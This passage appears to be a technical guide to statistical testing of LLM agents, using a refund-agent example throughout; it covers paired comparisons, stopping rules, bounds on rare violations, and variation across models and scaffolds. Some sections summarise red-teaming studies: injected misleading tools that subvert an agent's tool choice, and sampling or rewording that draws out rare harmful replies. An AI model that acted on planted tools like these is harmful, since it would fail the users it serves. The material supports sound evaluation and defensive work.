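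In one of Miller's examples, D is 1/9 and the models have no within-task variance, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. In another, the benchmark has 198 questions, D is again 1/9 and each model's W is 1/6. Going from one run per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) tested paired against unpaired analysis on 40 model comparisons from a public leaderboard of open models. Paired analysis needed fewer questions in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15. The leaderboard used question-answering benchmarks, so the reduction could be smaller for agents.

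Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with standard power calculators. Some return the number of questions per model for separate groups in a form that leaves out a factor of two. A user who then multiplies by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gets half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 questions, but three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried led to 515.

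### When the normal approximation fails

These formulas, like the interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred test items. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 tasks gets an interval of zero width, as if its success rate were certain to be 100%.

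Comparisons between two models had the same problem, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and keeps some width even when the observed rate is 0 or 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which is calculated by starting with a broad assumption about the possible rates and updating it with the results. For comparisons on small samples, they recommend Bayesian intervals.

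They accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold. But the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large samples, and nobody can say in general how large a sample the approximation needs. They also respond to the objection that Bayesian results depend on the starting assumption. In simulations where that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

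The warning applies strongly to violations. The simulations spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, but violation rates are usually near zero, where the normal approximation is least accurate. The normal formulas are still useful for planning a test, as long as the shop analyses the results with an exact test or a suitable interval. Even on a large benchmark, approximate and exact tests can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala cites a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which the approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054.

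### Running only part of a benchmark

Agent tasks are expensive to run, so an evaluator may want to run only some of a benchmark's tasks. Huang (2026) tested this approach in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* by replaying published results in random order, as if each task had just been run, and checking at each point whether the results so far supported the same conclusion as the complete benchmark.

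Huang's rule is to resample the observed tasks at least 200 times and recalculate the gap between the two agents each time. Agent A counts as better by more than a chosen threshold if the observed gap and at least 95% of the resampled gaps exceed that threshold. The opposite conclusion holds in the mirror-image case, and otherwise the comparison is unresolved. Either conclusion also requires tasks from every group in the benchmark, such as every software repository, in roughly their usual proportions.

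A fraction of the tasks counts as sufficient if the rule stays within several limits across all the replays. Of the comparisons in which A clears the threshold on the full benchmark, the rule may wrongly conclude the opposite in at most 5%, and the same limit applies to the comparisons in which A does not clear it. Unresolved cases stay in both totals, so a rule that leaves hard cases open can keep its error rates low. Of all comparisons, at most 5% may get a conclusion before the groups are covered, and at most 25% may remain unresolved. With a threshold of zero, where any lead on the full benchmark counts, the results were:

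- On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 15% of the 585 tasks sufficed.
- On τ-bench, 25% of 278 tasks sufficed.
- On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, it took 90%.
- On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 such tasks, even 95% was not enough.

On the two software benchmarks, the main obstacle was undecided comparisons. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the rule was already within its error limits but had left 94% of comparisons undecided, so reporting only the error rate would have made the short test look excellent. The number of tasks needed also depends heavily on the threshold. On SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough for a 5-point threshold and 35% for a 10-point one.

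Choosing the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the full cost but always failed to cover the benchmark's domains properly, and it led to wrong conclusions. (The τ-bench data cover only four agents, so those results are the least secure.)

The replay measures how well a partial run predicts the full result, but that result could itself be wrong, since a lead of one task out of 300 may be noise. Huang also notes that the study does not estimate performance on future tasks or validate a rule for stopping a live test.

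### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the two versions of the refund agent are equally good. The shop checks the results after every 50 tasks, up to 500, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%, and it rises with more checks. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for efficient evaluation, is motivated by the problem that confidence intervals designed for a fixed sample may fail when an evaluator keeps checking them and lets the data determine when to stop.

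One remedy is to plan the checks and make each one stricter. With ten evenly spaced checks, a significance level of about 1% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This approach is part of sequential analysis, which the statistician Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s for industrial quality control.

Another remedy lets the shop check as often as it likes by making a series of bets against the hypothesis that the versions are equally good. The shop starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on each discordant pair. The stake grows by half if only the old version broke the policy and shrinks by half if only the new one did. When the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. That limit equals the chance that an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly favours the new version.

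With 16 pairs favouring the new version and 4 favouring the old, the stake is about 41, and the shop can stop and declare an improvement. With 15 and 5 it is 14, which is too low to stop, although that split would be significant under McNemar's test on a fixed sample. The requirement is stricter because the shop can stop at any time. In Kotawala's analysis of public leaderboards, such methods roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to clear.

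Statisticians call the running stake an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies it to testers who choose each new test case based on earlier failures, as people probing an agent for weaknesses usually do. Classical tests assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, which these testers do not have.

Bayesian stopping rules usually end testing when an estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability given the model and data, is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. It also stops when more data would barely narrow the interval. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned attempts, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the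 attempts, and its scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average.

Low rates need more caution because a short run with no successes or no violations can produce a misleadingly narrow interval. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is.

In principle, a Bayesian conclusion does not depend on why the tester stopped, but it does depend on the statistical model. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The nine trials used question-answering and writing tasks, so they did not test agents that use tools. The method looks useful for deciding when repeated runs have become wasteful, but planned checks or an e-process are better for a team that needs a firm limit on false alarms in a comparison.

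### Comparing many agents

A shop that tests twenty prompts at the 5% significance level, none of which makes any difference, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement if the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.125% level, which multiplies the required number of tasks by about 2.1. The shop would then need 514 shared tasks instead of 244.

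Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's because it applies the full correction only to the comparison with the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares corrections in simulations and recommends Šidák's, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, for sets of intervals computed from fewer than 100 items.

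Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a wrong assumption that tasks are independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent led to at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. Using Holm's method and treating repositories, rather than tasks, as the independent units reduced this to 3.5%.

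Real leaderboards usually can't establish which of two closely ranked agents is better. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified, which form 45 pairs. With 95% intervals calculated separately for each pair and a minimum gap of 2 points, only five pairs had a stable winner, and 39 lacked either a clear leader or a large enough gap. With intervals that held for all the pairs at once, none had a winner.

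Some researchers leave their p-values uncorrected for multiple comparisons and tell readers how to allow for it. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing neutron instruments, reports more than a dozen tests and treats only those with p below 0.001 as confirmatory. It also reports the number of discordant pairs, so readers can see when a difference depends on only a few tasks. A deployer can often avoid the problem by naming one comparison and one outcome before the test starts and treating all other results as exploratory.

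### Exaggerated improvements

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. In the shop's earlier comparison, a new version reduced violations from 20% to 15%, and each version had its own 200 tasks. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so only an observed gap of more than 7.4 points is significant. Because the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it. The average such result would show an improvement of 9.7 points, nearly twice the real one.

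Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations using a tool that builds coding tasks from a repository's history. One configuration led the other by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, largely because it led by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the lead on that task had disappeared. The original lead came from a single unusually low score.

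Jarmak recommends setting δ in advance, as the smallest improvement that would change the decision. Calculating power afterwards, with the observed gap as δ, adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a gap exactly at the 5% threshold always gives a calculated power of about 50%.

### Whether the cost is justified

Running this many evaluations is expensive. Nine benchmark runs per agent, for two agents on 500 tasks, produce 9,000 trajectories, and the 36 runs per agent needed to detect a 1-point gain produce 36,000. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge the burden, particularly for academic groups like their own, but argue that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long run.

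That reply is convincing when a wrong choice would affect many customers, but not for every small gain. If a 1-point improvement would not change which agent the shop deploys, the shop has no reason to pay for 36 runs to detect it. A shop that cannot afford enough runs to detect a difference that matters should report the smallest difference it could have detected.

For a claim about new requests, a shop learns the most from a fixed number of runs by using as many tasks as possible and running each agent once on each task. But tasks cost money to write and check, so repeated runs can be worthwhile. If both agents have within-task variance W, and one task costs c times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per task is √(c × W/D). With the values from Miller's 198-question example, this gives about nine runs per task if a task costs 50 times as much as a run, and one if a task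 costs no more than a run. Variants of existing refund disputes cost less to write than new tasks, but they add less information because they are related.

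## How much testing it takes to show that violations are rare

Comparisons are difficult when an agent rarely breaks its rules, because testers find few violations to count. Suppose the shop will release the refund agent only if it breaks the policy in fewer than 1% of conversations. The agent attempts 100 tasks, people read every trajectory, and nobody finds a violation. An agent that breaks the policy in 2% of conversations would produce the same result about 13% of the time.

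### What zero violations shows

If the true violation rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication.

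| Tasks, none with a violation | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test has not ruled out anything lower than the bound.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any violation that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that when a study reports zero events, reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

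### A test that a good agent can pass

The same reasoning works when the test does turn up violations. The upper bound is then the rate at which seeing that many violations or fewer would have a 5% chance. This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, derives the interval by keeping every rate that a hypothesis test would not reject. One violation in 300 tasks gives an upper bound of 1.6%, and two give 2.1%. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end for a clean 300 is 1.2%.)

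Some tests have too few trials for any agent to pass. In one of Collins's examples, a tester wants to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 3%. This takes 152 trials without a failure, so even a perfect record in 100 trials is not enough.

A shop with a 1% limit might therefore require no violations in 300 tasks. That rule rejects most agents that exceed the limit, but also many that meet it. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.3% passes only 41% of the time. The shop can't fix this by retesting on new tasks until the agent passes, because an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

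A longer test that allows a few violations is less likely to fail a good agent, and it keeps the same limit. Each plan in the table passes an agent with a true violation rate of 1% at most 5% of the time.

| Tasks | Violations allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.3% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 41% | 22% |
| 475 | 1 | 58% | 31% |
| 630 | 2 | 71% | 39% |
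| 775 | 3 | 79% | 46% |
| 915 | 4 | 86% | 52% |

A test with 915 tasks that allows up to four violations has about the power that testers usually want for the 0.3% agent. An agent whose violation rate is half the limit would still fail nearly half the time. For that agent to pass four times in five, the test would need about 1,950 tasks and allow up to 12 violations. The shop has to choose the plan before it sees any results. It also has to be willing to release an agent that people have seen break the policy four times, which may be harder to defend than releasing one that had no violations in a weaker test.

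### Ten runs on each of 30 tasks

Running 30 tasks ten times each also produces 300 runs, but they are not independent trials. Suppose the agent skips the identity check whenever an order involves two gift cards, and 5% of customers bring such an order. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 tasks includes one, in which case no run will reveal the problem, however often the shop repeats the tasks. With 300 different tasks, the chance of missing the problem is about one in five million.

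If the agent behaves the same way each time it sees a task, the test contains only 30 independent trials, one per task, and the upper bound is 9.5%. The 1% bound would be right only if violations occurred at random, regardless of the task. A shop that does not know which case is closer to the truth should claim the 9.5% bound for new requests, for the same reason that it should cluster its standard errors.

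### A certificate from 1,000 trials

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, apply an exact bound to agents that choose tools from a registry to which outsiders can add entries. For each request, a search step shortlists ten tools from a pool of about 300 and a language model picks one. Each trial lasts ten rounds, during which another language model adds five misleading tools to the pool, observes which tool the agent picks, and writes more persuasive ones. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. The researchers pooled five batches of 200 trials and computed a single bound from all 1,000.

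Their certificate is an upper bound on the success rate, so it can show that an agent is unreliable but not that its failures are rare. When the added tools carried labels such as "[official]" but did not do the job, the bound was about 20%, meaning with 95% confidence that the agent failed in at least about 80% of such trials. On the original pool, the lower bounds on single-choice accuracy for the four agents tested ranged from 69% to 75%. Part of the gap comes from requiring ten correct choices in a row, since the upper bound after a single round was 50%. A tester could certify that failures are rare by applying the same method to the failure rate. Zero failures in 1,000 trials would put that rate below 0.3%.

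The bound depends on independent trials, so each trial draws a new request and a new sequence of tools, and its ten rounds count as one trial. The bound also holds only for misleading tools produced in this way, and a better generator might lower it further. A language model judged the choices, and its verdicts matched people's on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. Correcting the "suitable" verdicts that the audit found wrong moved the lowest bounds by at most 5 points. An error of that size would invalidate a claim of 0.3%, though it makes little difference to a finding of 20%.

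### The limits of failure-free testing

Some systems need failure rates far below those in the tables above. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is more reasonable than it looks, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

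Their argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On a standard Bayesian representation of that ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A refund agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a violation therefore has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one. At 10,000 tasks a day, it would finish those in about seven hours, and its chance of getting through the first day without a violation is 23%. The observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 100,000 years, before giving the system an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

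Better statistics cannot remove this limit, because there is too little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also examine evidence other than testing, such as a developer's record. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one an 11/12, or 92%, chance of meeting it, which is far too low for an airliner. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but they do not think it can be stronger by several orders of magnitude.

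Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that what a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that readers often attributed to them. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides that an output is correct. A shop could simulate 30,000 conversations today, but it would have to check whether its simulated customers behave like real ones and whether its grader can be trusted when measuring a failure rate of 0.01%. Testing can therefore still support moderate claims about agents. For much lower rates, counting tasks completed without a violation is not enough, and researchers have proposed several ways to supplement it.

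### Prior evidence

A Bayesian analysis can start from earlier evidence about the violation rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this when the count is zero, partly because the priors used to express ignorance give conflicting answers. For example, after no violations in 300 tasks, the expected rate is 0.33% with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, and 0.17% with the Jeffreys prior, another common default.

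The article also warns that relying on cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the shop's old agent broke the policy in 8 of 1,000 tasks and a new one broke it in none of 200. The upper bounds are 1.44% for the old agent and 1.49% for the new one, so a shop that compares bounds keeps the old agent. But with a uniform prior, the expected violation rates are 0.90% and 0.50%, which favours the new one.

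Evidence from an earlier system is useful only to the extent that the new system resembles it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. If the shop changes only the agent's greeting, last year's record is probably still relevant. If it replaces the model, the record may be of very little use, but a team that wants to release the agent has an obvious motive to believe it still applies.

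### Targeted stress tests

Testers can also concentrate on the situations most likely to cause violations. Suppose 2% of customers give details that do not match the account, and the refund agent breaks the policy only in those conversations. If 300 such conversations contain no violations, the violation rate among them is below 1%, and the overall rate is below 0.02%. Testers would need about 15,000 ordinary conversations to reach the same bound.

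The saving depends entirely on the word "only", and Littlewood and Strigini explain why that assumption is risky for software. Engineers can test a structure under heavier loads than it will meet in service and infer that it is safe under normal ones, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. But software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging. Stress testing does find failures. In the tool-selection study, the bound fell to 20% when the generator wrote new misleading tools in response to the agent's choices, compared with 37% when it ignored those choices. Neither figure estimates how often the agent would fail with an ordinary registry.

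Importance sampling uses deliberately provoked failures to estimate how often failures ordinarily occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful reply 100 times as often as the original, that reply counts as one hundredth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

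Their experiments also show that trying each request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once at temperature zero. When it answered each request 10,000 times at normal temperature, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

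The method needs access to the model's weights, which most deployers of commercial models do not have. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions, not on agents. They describe an extension to longer conversations, but the importance weights multiply from turn to turn, which would probably make the estimates much noisier for a long trajectory.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, which may be 0.1% or 1% even if the query has never produced a bad reply. They then use the pattern among the riskiest queries to estimate how high this probability will be for the worst query in a larger set.

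Each query has some probability of producing a violation, and Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 10 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 100 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln Q(n) is 6.9 at n = 10 and 4.6 at n = 100, or two thirds as large. Continuing the pattern gives 3.1 for one query in 1,000 and 2.0 for one in 10,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the test.

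They checked the forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would encourage a developer to release the model.

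A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a test that finds no violations gives no forecast at all. The more serious limitation is that the method assumes deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when users adapt their requests to the model's replies. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

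Applying the method to agents would take a lot of work. When Jones and colleagues could not read a probability directly from the model, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query. For the refund agent, each sample would be a whole conversation that someone would have to check for violations.

### Severity

In a violation rate, a $5 refund to the wrong card counts the same as a deleted database. The usual remedy is to define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity when one occurs. Rabanser and colleagues use this definition, with severity weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 1% both have a risk of 0.01.

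The average loss is a reasonable measure when losses are frequent and small enough to absorb. Suppose one refund agent wrongly pays out $20 in 1% of conversations, and another makes a $20,000 mistake once in 100,000. Both lose an average of 20 cents per conversation. At 10,000 conversations a day, the first costs about $2,000 a day and the second costs $20,000 about every ten days. A large retailer might not care which agent it has, but a small shop might not survive the second agent's first mistake.

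The two agents would also get very different test results. In 300 tasks, the first would make about three mistakes, while the second would have a 99.7% chance of making none. The second agent's measured risk would then be zero, because all of its expected loss comes from violations that a test this small will probably miss. When a single violation could be catastrophic, the deployer therefore needs a separate limit on severe violations, whatever the average loss is.

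Proving such a limit by testing is rarely practical. If the worst possible mistake costs $1 million, 3,000 clean tasks show only that the expected loss is at most $1,000 per conversation, and lowering that bound to 10 cents would take about 30 million clean tasks. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidance that barred safety assessments from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

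The shop can do something similar by having its payment system reject any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests. The same 3,000 clean tasks then put an upper bound of 10 cents per conversation on the expected loss from wrongful refunds. The cap does not stop the agent from giving a customer's address to a stranger, so that violation needs a separate safeguard.

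## Testing across several models and scaffolds

Suppose the forced identity check halves violations by the shop's refund agent in a test with enough tasks. The shop can conclude that the check helps this agent, but not that it helps refund agents in general, because the shop has tested it on only one model in one scaffold.

Which models to test depends on the claim. Testers need several models to support a claim about a safeguard, a benchmark or agents in general, because the tested models serve as a sample of a wider population. If the claim is about one product, they need to test the exact model and scaffold that customers will interact with, and test again when either changes.

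### How many models a general claim needs

The sign test is the simplest way to treat models as a sample. The tester records only whether violations fell or rose on each model. If the check made no difference, violations would be equally likely to fall or rise on each model. The chance of all five models changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625 (the factor of 2 covers both directions). This is above the 5% significance threshold, so the sign test cannot give a significant result with five or fewer models, however large the improvement on each. With six models, the chance is 0.031, which is below the threshold.

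Six models are enough only if all six improve. If one model doesn't improve, the tester needs nine in total, and if two don't, twelve. If the check helps 90% of models, all six models in a panel will improve only 53% of the time, whereas at least ten out of twelve will improve 89% of the time.

The sign test ignores the size of each improvement. A tester can use the sizes by treating the model as a random effect. This means assuming that each model's true improvement is drawn from some distribution, then estimating that distribution's average and spread. If the true improvements have a standard deviation of τ across models, the standard error of the average over M models is at least τ/√M. Extra tasks and runs reduce only the measurement error on each model, so they can't make up for too few models.

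In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, giving them 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. The bank's 40-section manual paraphrases EU rules on credit, payments and refunds. One scaffold added a reviewer, the same model instructed to check every action and message before it took effect. Across all four models, the reviewer cut violations from 9.6% of runs to 6.4% (p < 0.001).

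That is strong evidence about these four models, but the gain varied widely between them. The share of cases handled correctly rose by 8.3, 3.9, 1.2 and 0 percentage points, and Huyut describes the benefit as "a property of these models and this policy, not a law". If the four are treated as a sample of all models, the average gain is 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 9.2. Testing unlimited cases on the same four models would narrow the interval only to about 5 points either side of the average. Testing eight models would narrow it just enough to exclude zero, if the average and spread stayed the same.

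A random-effects analysis needs enough models to estimate how much they vary. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models keep track of where information came from. It repeats its main analysis treating its six models as a random sample, and reports that the estimate of the variance between them is very imprecise. With six models, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The repeated analysis also lets only the models' overall rates differ, but to generalise about a safeguard, a tester has to let the safeguard's effect differ between models too.

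The usual corrections for clustered data in standard software can give too many false positives when a study tests few models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports false positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 models, instead of the nominal 5%. A common rule of thumb is to have about 50 clusters (here, models), but few agent studies could test that many. The interval above avoids most of this error by using the t distribution, which allows for small samples, but it still assumes that the effects are roughly normal.

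In practice, testers choose models that are available and affordable rather than drawing them at random, so their results apply to models like those. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds no clear principles for deciding what a representative sample of language models would be.

Repeated runs of one model do not count as extra models, because all its replies come from the same parameters and training. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, warns that counting these replies as independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

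### Models that share faults

The sign test also assumes that the models are independent. If two of the six are near-copies, the six provide only about as much evidence as five. The formula for families of tasks also applies to models, so six models whose results have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture,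 and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn its mistakes, and outsiders may not know that the two are connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

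Models often make the same mistakes, so each added model provides less information than an independent one would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are likely for any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that and still found excess agreement among 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how much two models' writing differs by compressing the models' answers to open-ended prompts together and separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and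 0.086 for those with the least similar. They calculated uncertainty by resampling models rather than the 703 pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent.

Models from the same company can behave very differently. In the game experiments by Mammadli and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 took the aggressive option in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

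These studies used questions and simple games, not agents with tools. They also measured how similarly models behave, whereas a safeguard test depends on how similarly the safeguard affects them. Two models could make the same mistakes and still respond differently to an identity check. Until someone measures this for agents, a cautious tester will count closely related models as one.

### Scaffolds can change the ranking

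Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 in two scaffolds, changing nothing else. Its success rate was 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there (34.4%) than in nano-agent (31.4%). A tester who used only R2E-Gym would have judged the two models about equal, although Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent.

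Rule compliance can shift in the same way. In Huyut's bank, Qwen3.8-flash-next was the best of the four models with the reviewer, handling 93.6% of cases correctly. It was the worst, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the relevant section of the manual instead of having the whole text in its prompt. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five scaffolds. A test of whether scaffold effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that they do is only suggestive. In every scaffold, the models often miscounted days, and accuracy on cases about the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan never exceeded 71%.

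*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a larger study, appears to contradict this. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point.

But the average hides large effects in opposite directions. The third scaffold splits each question into parts for separate calls to the model. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the scaffold's effect comes from how it presents the questions, because most of the separate calls omit the multiple-choice options. The benchmarks also used questions rather than actions in an environment. Still, a deployer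 who relied on the average would misjudge both models.

### "Identical Runs, Different Results"

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how models and scaffolds interact by repeating one task 584 times. The task was to improve a program that trains a classifier to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each run could try up to 40 experiments, with a fixed amount of computing time. The researchers scored the program each run delivered on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

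The study began with six scaffolds on six hosted open-weight models, with three runs each. It then ran three of the scaffolds, pi, Hermes and OpenCode, 52 times on each of two models under fixed settings, for a total of 312 runs. Another 156 runs repeated this on GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of the two models. The table gives the average scores of the runs that obeyed the task's rules.

| Scaffold | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
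|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 | 0.7513 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 | 0.7446 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 | 0.7455 |

OpenCode is the best scaffold and pi the worst on GLM-5.3 Flash, but they swap places on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The gain from a better model also depends on the scaffold. Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0152 in pi, but by only 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode.

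These differences are small compared with the variation between identical runs. The six averages for the first two models span 0.0095, while the standard deviation across repeated runs of one model and scaffold is typically 0.0107. If a team ran two scaffolds three times each on the same model, the scaffold with the lower average in these results would score higher 28% to 44% of the time.
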